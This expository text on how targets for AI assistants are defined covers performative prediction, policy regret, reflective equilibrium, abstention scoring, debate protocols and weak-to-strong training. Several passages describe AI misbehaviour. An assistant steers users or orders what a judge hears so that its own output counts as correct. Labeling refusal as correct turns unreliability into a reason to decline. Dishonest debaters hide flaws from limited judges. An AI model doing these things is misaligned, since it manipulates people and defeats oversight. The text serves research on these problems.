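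The optimal announcement is 75%, although it makes the true share only 65%. The loss for each user is the squared difference between the announced share and 1 if she prefers frank feedback, or 0 if she doesn't. The average loss is 0.2375 at 75% and 0.2431 at 58.3%. The inaccurate announcement has the lower loss because it makes users more alike and therefore easier to predict. A developer who searches for the optimal point is therefore rewarding the assistant for steering its users.

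Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point under a condition on three numbers. The first, ε, limits how far the data move when the settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least γ, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β as the data or the settings change. If

ε < γ/β,

each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the example, ε is 0.4 and γ/β is 1, so the distance falls by 60% each time. If users overreacted, so that each extra point in the announcement moved the true share by 1.2 points, retraining would move the announcement away from the balance point until it reached 0% or 100%.

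Under the same assumptions, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data. Stable and optimal points are therefore close together when people react only weakly to the model.

The curvature assumption is a serious limitation for AI assistants, because a neural network's loss usually doesn't satisfy it. Perdomo and colleagues showed that without this assumption, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weakly people react.

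Convergence is also weak evidence that the result is what people intended. In Bob's case, doing nothing is stable if he is natural, and showing conspiracy theories is stable if he is influenced. Retraining on his current judgments would leave either policy unchanged, however many times it was repeated. If complaints stop after several rounds of correction, the developer may have found the intended behavior, or users may have adapted to the assistant.

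### Policy regret

Ordinary regret assumes that the comparator would have faced the same labels as the learner. This is false if the labels depend on earlier responses. Suppose an assistant can answer in a confident or a cautious tone. A user would accept either tone in the first answer, but if that answer is confident, she feels misled and rejects everything afterwards.

An assistant that starts with a confident answer makes 9,999 errors in 10,000 rounds. On the labels the labeler actually gave, "always confident" and "always cautious" would each have made 9,999 errors too, so the assistant's regret relative to those two policies is zero. Yet an assistant that had been cautious from the start would have made no errors, because the labeler would have given different labels.

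Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a different measure in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Let ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t when it depends on all responses so far. Then

ordinary regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min_y Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y);

policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min_y Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret changes only the current response and keeps the learner's history. Policy regret compares what happened with what would have happened if the learner had given response y from the beginning. In the example, policy regret is 9,999.

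No learner can guarantee low policy regret if people never forget. Another user might react the same way to a cautious first answer, and the assistant can't know which kind of user it has. Whatever the assistant does first, one of the two will reject everything that follows, so it makes about 5,000 errors on average if both kinds of user are equally likely.

Arora and colleagues showed that if the reaction depends only on the last m responses, a learner can keep its policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), even if it sees only the loss of the response it gave. The learner divides the run into blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds (about 22 rounds when T is 10,000) and gives the same response throughout each block. Reactions to the previous block affect only the first few rounds of each new one, so the average loss in a block is close to the loss the response would have if the learner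 always gave it.

The same idea applies to product tests. A developer who switches between two styles from message to message measures how people react to each style after seeing a mixture of both. To learn how they would react to one style alone, she has to keep each group of users on one style long enough for the effects of the previous style to wear off. For habits and beliefs, that could take months.

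Policy regret corrects the comparison, but the developer still has to specify the losses. If Bob judges each step as he is at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for 10,000 rounds earns 999,800 and leaving him alone earns 100,000, so an assistant that leaves him alone has a policy regret of 899,800. If natural Bob judges every step, the same assistant has zero policy regret.

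## Targets defined by what people would conclude on reflection

Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree, and Carroll and colleagues saw no general method for choosing which version of a person should judge. One candidate is the version who knows the facts, has heard the best arguments and has had time to think. The intended behavior is then what people would conclude at the end of reflection, and their judgments today are early stages of that process.

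Let fₙ(x) be a judge's verdict on request x after n rounds of reflection, so that f₀(x) is her present verdict. The target is the limit f∞, which assigns to each request the verdict the sequence settles on. If the limit exists, it is an ordinary target function, although no judge can yet tell the developer its labels.

### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described such a process in the 1950s, when he asked what justifies the rules of logic. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he thought that people justify a rule by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences they accept, and an inference by showing that it follows the rules. He admitted that this looks circular, but thought that rules and inferences need no justification beyond this agreement.

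John Rawls applied the method to justice in 1971 and called it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that account for them, then revises the judgments and principles until they agree. Suppose a judge believes that an assistant should never reveal a home address, but also that it should tell an ambulance crew where a patient lives. She can add an exception to the principle or give up her verdict about the ambulance crew, and either change takes her from one stage to the next.

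In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person makes only small changes to her initial judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls favored, she also considers every plausible rival principle and the arguments for it, and may end up with very different views. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process.

He offered the method as a way to justify beliefs, and said it doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. If there are such truths, a person could reach equilibrium and still be wrong. Making the equilibrium the target goes beyond his proposal.

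*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI's goal be defined by what people would want on reflection. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It is coherent where these extrapolated wishes agree. In a later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things.

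### What the limit needs

The limit exists only if the verdict on each request eventually stops changing. If the judge alternates forever between "answer" and "decline", the target is undefined for that request.

Even if the verdict on each request eventually settles, there may be no stage at which all the verdicts have settled. Suppose there are infinitely many requests, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the verdict on request n changes for the last time at stage n. Every request then has a final verdict, but after a million stages, the verdict on every request numbered above a million has yet to change for the last time.

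The limit must also be the same wherever she starts and in whatever order she meets the arguments. Yudkowsky names three problems an extrapolation can have. Spread means that it could come out in several ways. Muddle means that the person contradicts herself, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now.

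Finally, someone has to specify the process of reflection. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model of it in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) explain in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, a person in that model looks for a theory that is systematic and accounts for her commitments, while staying faithful to those she began with. These three aims can conflict, so the model gives each a weight. Goodman's description of the method doesn't specify the weights, and different weights can lead to different end points.

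### Opposite verdicts from the same considerations

Suppose a woman's father has dementia and keeps asking for his son, who is dead. She asks an AI assistant to write letters in the son's name. A judge deciding whether the assistant should do it has to weigh the comfort the letters would give the father against the fact that he can't consent to being deceived.

The judge finds the considerations equally strong, so comfort adds 2 points for answering and deception subtracts 2. She also has a common bias of giving half weight to anything that goes against the verdict she currently favors. She starts with a score of zero.

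| Order | Score after the first | Score after the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, then deception | +2 | 2 − 1 = +1 | Answer |
| Deception, then comfort | −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Decline |

More reflection of the same kind doesn't make the two verdicts agree. If she favors answering and weighs both considerations again, comfort counts for 2 and deception for 1, so her score is still +1. If she favors declining, her score is still −1. Both verdicts are stable, even though the same person has considered the same facts by the same method.

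She might notice her bias and correct it. Each consideration would then count in full, her score would be zero, and she would have no verdict. Correcting the bias would not reveal a right answer, because only the bias had produced an answer.

Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria depending on the course of her reflection. This matters less if the method only has to justify beliefs, because two conflicting views could both be reasonable. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing two equilibria back to where they diverged and asking which choice was better. That helps when one choice was a mistake, but here the two histories differ only in order.

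### Evidence on convergence

Baumgaertner and Lassiter studied how common such divergence might be by simulating agents that reflect. In their model, a case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases may differ from the central one. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or change the central case.

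For example, take a principle that accepts every case that differs from YYYN in at most one of four features. The agent considers NYYY, which differs in two, and intuits that it is acceptable. Replacing YYYN in the principle with either NYYN or YYYY would accommodate this intuition equally well. If no other intuition conflicts with the new principle, the agent is in equilibrium either way. The two new principles each accept five of the 16 possible cases but share only two, so the two equilibria disagree on six cases.

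With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, not counting "accept everything" and "reject everything". Two agents that each landed on one at random would agree less than 1% of the time. In the simulations, groups of ten agents usually spread out over several equilibria, even though the model guaranteed that each agent would reach one. Starting from the same principle wasn't enough to prevent this. All ten agreed only in a few settings where they shared a great deal, such as their intuitions, the order of the cases and their way of resolving conflicts.

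In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) reports a more encouraging result. His simulations produced no unique end point either, but reflection increased agreement. Both results can be true, since views can move closer together without becoming the same. Neither result shows how much real people would converge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents never talk to each other or reverse a verdict, and the two researchers suspect that real communities reach agreement partly through interaction.

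Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' verdicts. Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A short exercise can't show where years of thought would lead, but this result is evidence against the idea that a little more care removes order effects.

Discussion might do better than private reflection, but a developer would still need to know whether the participants had persuaded each other or had given in to the most confident person, because both would look like convergence.

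### Repairs when the end points differ

A developer who finds several end points could choose one process, accept all the end points, or act only where they agree. The two equilibria in the 16-case example show how each choice affects the target.

| Repair | Type of target | Effect on the 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one process | Target function | One correct verdict on each |
| Accept every end point | Set-valued target | Either verdict is correct on 6 |
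| Act only where all end points agree | Partial target | Defined on 10, undefined on 6 |

The theorems about target functions apply again once the developer chooses one process, but her choice may itself decide the disputed question. If she decides that judges should always hear about comfort first, she has also decided that the assistant should write the letters.

Accepting every end point of reflection avoids favoring one of them. However, an assistant that may pick either verdict on each of the six disputed cases can behave in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and only two of these match an end point. In the other 62, it could treat similar cases differently in ways that nobody would endorse on reflection.

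Acting only when every end point of reflection gives the same verdict is cautious, but the share of requests this covers shrinks quickly as the number of end points grows. Suppose each end point independently has a 95% chance of giving the most common verdict on a request. The verdicts of ten end points would all match on about 60% of requests, and those of a hundred on about 0.6%. Requiring only a large majority would cover more requests, but the developer would have to choose how large.

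Yudkowsky's proposal is closest to this last repair. Where the extrapolation diverges, the AI should leave options open for people to decide later, and if the spread and muddle are too great, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Under his proposal, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. Two days after writing these rules, he decided they might not belong in the starting design, because a built-in need for compromise could make it too hard to change the rules later.

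The asymmetry makes sense when an AI can wait, but an assistant that has just received a request can't always wait, because declining is also a response. If it declines whenever the end points of reflection disagree, it follows the ones that imply it should decline.

### Three objections to idealized values

Philosophers call the values a person would hold after reflection her idealized values. Critics object that the idea is circular, indeterminate and passive.

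The circularity arises in choosing the process of reflection. Giving the judge all the facts helps with cases like Fred's, but facts don't determine how much weight she should give to simplicity or to intuition. We could let her present self choose the process, but she may be torn about that too, and if her choice settled the question, she couldn't be mistaken about which process is best. If we let her idealized self choose, we first need to specify the process that produces that self. Approval from the person who comes out of a process isn't enough to justify it, because successful brainwashing also produces that approval.

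A defender can reply that nobody has to specify the whole process in advance. The judge approves one modest step, such as checking a fact or sleeping on a decision, and the slightly wiser judge this produces approves the next. Yudkowsky similarly wants programmers to start with a satisfactory definition of volition and let it find a better one. But even if each judge approves the next step, the original judge could be appalled by the hundredth. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, each the best by its own criterion, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. That is reasonable, but it relies on an idea of "good" that doesn't come from any one of the end points.

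The objection about indeterminacy starts from order effects like the one in the letters example. Suppose a novel would convince the judge that privacy hardly matters, but not if she had read a certain memoir first. The novel contains no false claims. It may have given her an insight, or it may have swayed her without giving her any. If her idealized values are the standard, we have no independent truth to check which one happened.

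The best reply is that some vagueness is tolerable. A person's possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal and still all condemn torturing animals for fun. Their shared conclusions would provide a partial target, and its usefulness depends on how much they agree about. A defender can also hope that the different paths of reflection eventually converge, but this is an empirical claim, and the simulations give it only limited support.

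The charge of passivity is that a person who always defers to her idealized self never decides anything. Suppose the correct verdict is whatever she would decide with full information. For us, this definition points to an answer. Once she has full information and asks what to decide, it gives her only

f∞(x) = f∞(x),

which is true whether she answers or declines. At some point she has to choose without a standard to consult, and her choice then creates the standard. She might also learn that her idealized self would be cruel, and refuse to follow it.

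Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He thinks a grand unifying theory of morality is unlikely, so people will have to make the decision to find the answer, and can't just ask what they would decide. A defender could also base the standard on what the person would desire, since she doesn't have to choose her desires. And if she would reject a cruel idealized version of herself, the process should have taken that into account.

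Passivity is a smaller problem for an assistant, which only needs to predict a person's choice. But if the person would choose differently on different occasions, even a perfect prediction would give probabilities for several choices instead of a single answer.

### Learning values or defining them

If the judge's choice creates the standard, the developer isn't discovering a standard that already existed. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong explains the difference with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. There is a fact about this, though nobody has searched closely enough to be certain of it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England. Argentina won officially, but Diego Maradona scored the first goal with his hand. We already know everything relevant, so any remaining dispute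 about the "proper" winner is about what we mean by winning.

Researchers often describe value learning as if it were the first question. They assume that a person has a true reward function R and propose a procedure P to estimate it. Armstrong thinks most of this work actually uses P to define the person's values. If so, P can't give the wrong answer, because there was no answer before P defined one. The developer should ask whether P is a good definition for her purpose. He adds that even if R exists, nobody has defined it satisfactorily, which makes it hard to design a procedure that converges on it.

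The distinction matters because people can exploit a definition. If victory means the official result, a team can win by breaking the rules when the referee isn't looking. Similarly, if the correct response is whatever the judge concludes after hearing both considerations, an assistant that chooses which one she hears first can make either response correct. It could tell her about comfort first, write the letters, and make no error by this standard. It has more control over the target than an assistant that merely influences Bob, because here the conclusion it influences defines the correct response.

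A developer can reduce this risk by defining the target as what the judge would conclude if someone with no interest in the result chose the order. The assistant then can't change the correct answer by what it tells the judge, though it can still distort the developer's evidence about that answer. Extrapolated volition is similarly defined by a hypothetical. The developer still has to decide what counts as having no interest, and the judge might reach different verdicts depending on which order that person chose.

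### Error against a standard that supplies no labels

Suppose all these problems are solved and the end point is unique. The developer still can't train on it, because her labels come from people at the current stage. Let e be the share of requests on which the assistant disagrees with the current stage, and d the share on which the current stage disagrees with the limit. Then

|d − e| ≤ error against the limit ≤ d + e.

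The developer can measure how often the assistant departs from the judge's present verdicts (e), but not how often those verdicts differ from the ones she would reach on reflection (d). Suppose one of the 1,024 warning-sign rules matches her present verdicts exactly. An assistant using the halving algorithm then departs from those verdicts at most ten times over 10,000 requests. If reflection would eventually reverse 1,500 of those verdicts, the assistant makes between 1,490 and 1,510 errors by the final standard.

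Similarly, an assistant with low dynamic regret can follow the judge closely from one stage to the next, but it will approach the limit only if she does.

To say anything about the limit, the developer needs a bound on d. One way to get it is to assume that reflection changes fewer verdicts each time. If stage k changes a share c of the verdicts, and every later stage changes at most r times as many as the one before, with r below 1, then the distance still to go is at most

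c · r / (1 − r).

With c = 4%, this is 4% if r = 0.5 and 36% if r = 0.9. The value of r depends on how people reflect, so learning theory can't determine it.

Shrinking changes don't guarantee that a judge's verdicts will settle. If stage k of her reflection changes 10%/k of them, the hundredth stage changes only 0.1%, but the later changes add up without limit, so she could seem almost settled and still go on to reverse most of her verdicts.

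A developer can at least measure how much one more period of reflection changes judges' verdicts. She could pick 400 requests at random and ask the judges to reconsider their verdicts after a month of reading and discussion. If 60 verdicts change, the earlier and later verdicts differ on about 15% of all requests, give or take 3.5 percentage points. She could then train on the later verdicts, but further reflection might change those too.

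She could also predict the end point and ask someone to inspect it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would either approve or veto the predicted outcome. But the Last Judge also belongs to the current stage. Yudkowsky points out that a visitor from the America of 1800 would have been horrified by parts of the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto could therefore stop a process that had worked as easily as one that had gone badly wrong.

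## Targets that depend on abilities the system or its judges lack

No judge has finished reflecting, so the end point of reflection is unavailable. A target can also depend on what an assistant or its judges can do. An assistant that often gets a question wrong may be right to say "I don't know", while a more capable one should answer it. Some answers are too hard for any available judge to check, so nobody can label them right or wrong.

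### Answering or abstaining

Suppose a developer scores responses to factual questions by giving 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If an assistant's answer is correct with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only if p is above 80%. A model that is right 60% of the time would lose one point per question on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is right 99% of the time would gain 0.95 points, so it should answer. If training turns the first model into the second, the correct response changes, although the question, the facts and the scoring rule have stayed the same.

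Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general rule that if a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t), which is 4 for a threshold of 80% and 9 for 90%. They argue that language models make things up partly because most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice even with a 1% chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed grade this way. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, because without one no single model is best, except one that is always right.

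Adding p to the input makes the target a function again. It answers when p is above 80% and abstains otherwise. But a model that always gives the same answer to a question is right either every time or never, so 60% has to be its accuracy on some group of questions. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions, the easy ones, and 25% of the time on the other half. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it should always abstain. If it can, it should answer only the easy ones, which earns an average of 0.375 points per question across all the questions. The correct response therefore depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well it can recognize its errors.

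*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to produce answers from the ability to choose which ones to show. One language model, Qwen3-14B, produced all the candidate answers, and the researchers compared ways of choosing among them. When they used the model's own confidence, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions, they showed answers to 20.2% of the questions in a trivia dataset, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. When they used a separately trained selector, they showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On a second dataset, however, the selector scored slightly worse than always abstaining.

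### Labels that training makes out of date

Developers can train a model to abstain by first testing what it knows. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a method called R-Tuning, in which the developer labels each training question "sure" or "unsure" according to whether the starting model answered it correctly. The labels therefore describe the model before training changes it.

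Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On questions people typed into a search engine, its share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. If a developer had labeled those questions by whether the original model got them right, at least 17.6% of the labels would have been out of date after training.

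Their own method, KARL, updates the labels during training. For each question, it samples several responses from the current model. If at least one is correct, KARL rewards correct answers and penalizes abstaining; otherwise it rewards abstaining. The table gives their results for the same model and questions. The last two columns show scores with a penalty of 1 or 4 points per wrong answer.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty 4 |
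|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −182.5 |
| Reward only for correct answers | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −118.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −48.8 |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | −11.1 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −24.1 |

KARL scores highest with a penalty of 1, and the fixed rewards score highest with a penalty of 4. At a penalty of 4, a model that always abstained would score zero and beat all five. Nobody trained these models for that penalty, so this isn't a failure of training. *TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 correspond to a threshold of 50%.

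Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty on wrong answers. On difficult math problems, the model trained with no penalty answered nearly everything and got 11.4% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong, but it abstained on 34.39% of the problems and answered only 63% correctly, compared with about 89% for the first model. On logic puzzles, no model was best at every penalty.

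Stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Models also apply their own thresholds when given none. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be the right policy for a penalty of about 0.6.

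Rewarding abstention too early can also keep a model from improving. Gao and colleagues found that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 often led models to abstain on almost everything early in training. Once every sampled response to a question is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. A model that is right 38.7% of the time and can't tell which answers are right should abstain when the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, but if it always abstains, it will never reach 56.3% accuracy.

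### The dilemma for realizability

To ask whether the hypothesis class contains the target, a developer first has to decide whose abilities define the target.

Suppose the target is defined as the best the system can do, meaning the function in its class with the highest expected score. If there is such a function, the class contains it by definition, even if the class's only member is "always abstain". The halving bound for that class is log₂ 1 = 0 mistakes, so an assistant that never answers anything meets the target every time.

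Suppose instead that the developer defines the target as what an ideal system that knows every answer would do. Kalai and colleagues discuss questions that require decrypting a coded message. A correct answer exists, but if the code is secure, no efficient program can find it. So no class of efficient programs contains the target, and the developer could have known this from her definition without looking at her model or data.

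Moving closer to the ideal system can also make an assistant worse. Under the 0-1 loss against the ideal answers, a model that always abstains has an error rate of 100%. If it starts answering everything and is right 60% of the time, its error rate falls to 40%, but its average score under the scoring rule with a penalty of 4 falls from 0 to −1.

### Whether one's own failings change what one ought to do

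Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. In a 1986 paper, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss Professor Procrastinate, whom a colleague has invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He can do this, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as being over whether facts about how a person would freely act help determine her obligations. The philosopher Jennie Louise explains that actualists judge each option by what would actually happen if the person chose it, while possibilists judge it by the best outcome it makes possible. Actualism therefore implies that the professor should decline, and possibilism implies that he should accept.

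Suppose a company asks an assistant to move its customer records to a new database. The assistant can carry out every step, but it usually stops halfway and leaves the records unusable. Two developers could agree on these facts and still label the request differently. An actualist would label it "decline", and a possibilist would label it "accept".

Training the assistant to accept will lead it to ruin some databases unless it also learns to finish. But labeling declining as correct makes the assistant's unreliability a justification for declining. Because declining is then never recorded as an error, the developer's error count gives her no reason to make the assistant more reliable.

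Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they accept both that the professor ought to say no and that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but they argue that he can still do everything he ought. His reason to say no is that he would fail to write after saying yes, and if he did say yes and write, he would no longer have that reason. Another passage, in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), separates how to evaluate options from which options to consider.

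The correct label therefore depends on how much of the task a developer labels at once. It is "decline" if she labels only the assistant's first reply, and "accept and finish" if she labels the whole task. Her records would contain both labels, and both would be correct.

The comparison with the professor is imperfect, because he could choose to write the review, while a model that is right 60% of the time can't choose to be right. But it is often unclear what a model "can" do. KARL counts a question as one the model can answer if any sampled answer is correct. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives eight independent answers, there is about a 94% chance that at least one is right. The method would then penalize the model for abstaining, even though, with a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, it would lose 2.5 points on average by answering. KARL's rule is closer to possibilism,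 and the confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues are closer to actualism. A developer could reasonably use a rule like KARL's in training, where wrong answers do little harm, and a confidence threshold once people rely on the answers.

### Debate before a limited judge

All these scoring rules require somebody to know whether an answer was right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks that are too hard for people to perform or to judge. It proposes that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, for instance the system that gave the most useful true information.

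In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice suggests that the judge go to Alaska on vacation, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport or know about the service. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that experiments have to show whether this is true in a given setting.

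We can turn the game into a definition of correctness. For a yes-or-no question q, let Alice argue for "yes", and let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be 1 if the judge sides with her after the statements x₀, x₁, … and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is "yes" if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In other words, Alice can win whatever Bob says. If the debate has a fixed length and the statements determine the judge's verdict, either Alice or Bob can always force a win. The game therefore defines a target function that covers every question, including those that otherwise have no right answer. However, a different judge may define a different function, much as different idealized judges did.

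The main theorem of Irving and colleagues concerns PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with unlimited time but with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For any such problem, there is a judge whose computing time has the same kind of limit and who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally.

They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but suppose Alice claims there are 173. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she gives the true figure of 97 for the numbers up to 512, she has to claim 76 for the rest, where there are only 75. Bob points to the upper half, and she has to divide that in turn. After ten rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether that one number is prime, although Alice's claim was about all 1,024.

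The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge suits the problem and applies the rule H without error. Each problem in PSPACE has a right answer before anyone debates it, so the theorem shows that debate can recover a target that already exists. If a question has no answer apart from the debate, there is no correct answer to compare the winner's with.

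*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the transcript. For any problem that debate can decide, the number of places she has to check grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes later studies that compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. When the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, human and AI judges were more accurate with debate.

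### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the example with 1,024 numbers, Bob could count the primes himself. If the range went up to 2²⁰⁴⁸, the debate would take only 2,048 rounds, but no real Bob could tell which half contained the error.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that this problem also appears in ordinary debates. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be correct, and one is wrong. If the honest debater doesn't know which, she can only say that every step has a small chance of being wrong, which an opponent could also say about a sound argument. A judge who checked ten steps at random would miss the error 99% of the time.

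Barnes and Christiano use the number RSA-2048 as a simplified example. Mathematicians can prove that it has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. His opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but she might have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody knows how to do that.

When debaters have limited ability, the outcome of the game again depends on what they can do. Perfect debaters would establish that RSA-2048 has factors, but real ones might not. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a result only if the debaters have enough computing power to verify it. Their experiments also led them to ask which of two answers was better instead of which was true, because the truth of many claims was ambiguous.

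### What later protocols can establish

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2023, ensures that an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), it does this by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. That gives up the main advantage of debate, which was that most of the argument could stay unwritten.

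Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have Alice divide her claim into subclaims and Bob estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither of them knows which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

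However, Bob can also defeat a sound argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed.)

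*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. A random paper from her two thirds then has at least a 1/4 chance of being wrongly counted, and ρ is 4. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error could change the result, so Bob would have to check all 50, and ρ is 50.

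If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim in one debate, so 300 debates have an over 99% chance of exposing it. With 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. The guarantee holds for every question, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only to get verdicts.

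The gain disappears for arguments in which every subclaim must be true, as in most mathematical proofs. In these arguments ρ equals the number of subclaims, so finding a flaw can take as long as checking every step. Even when 50 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice loses if that is her only argument and the protocol caps ρ at 4. A developer using such a protocol can trust a win for Alice, but a loss doesn't show that her claim was false.

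Both papers model human judgment as a fixed function that always gives the same verdict on the same small question. In the kidney experiments, people changed their answers to a contested case between occasions almost 20% of the time. If a debate ends in such a question, the winner may depend on the judge and the day, and repeating the debate 300 times will not reveal a correct answer.

### Training strong models on weak labels

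Another approach is to train a system on imperfect labels and hope that it outperforms its teachers. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using small language models in place of human judges. They trained the small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the larger models consistently outperformed their weak teachers, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

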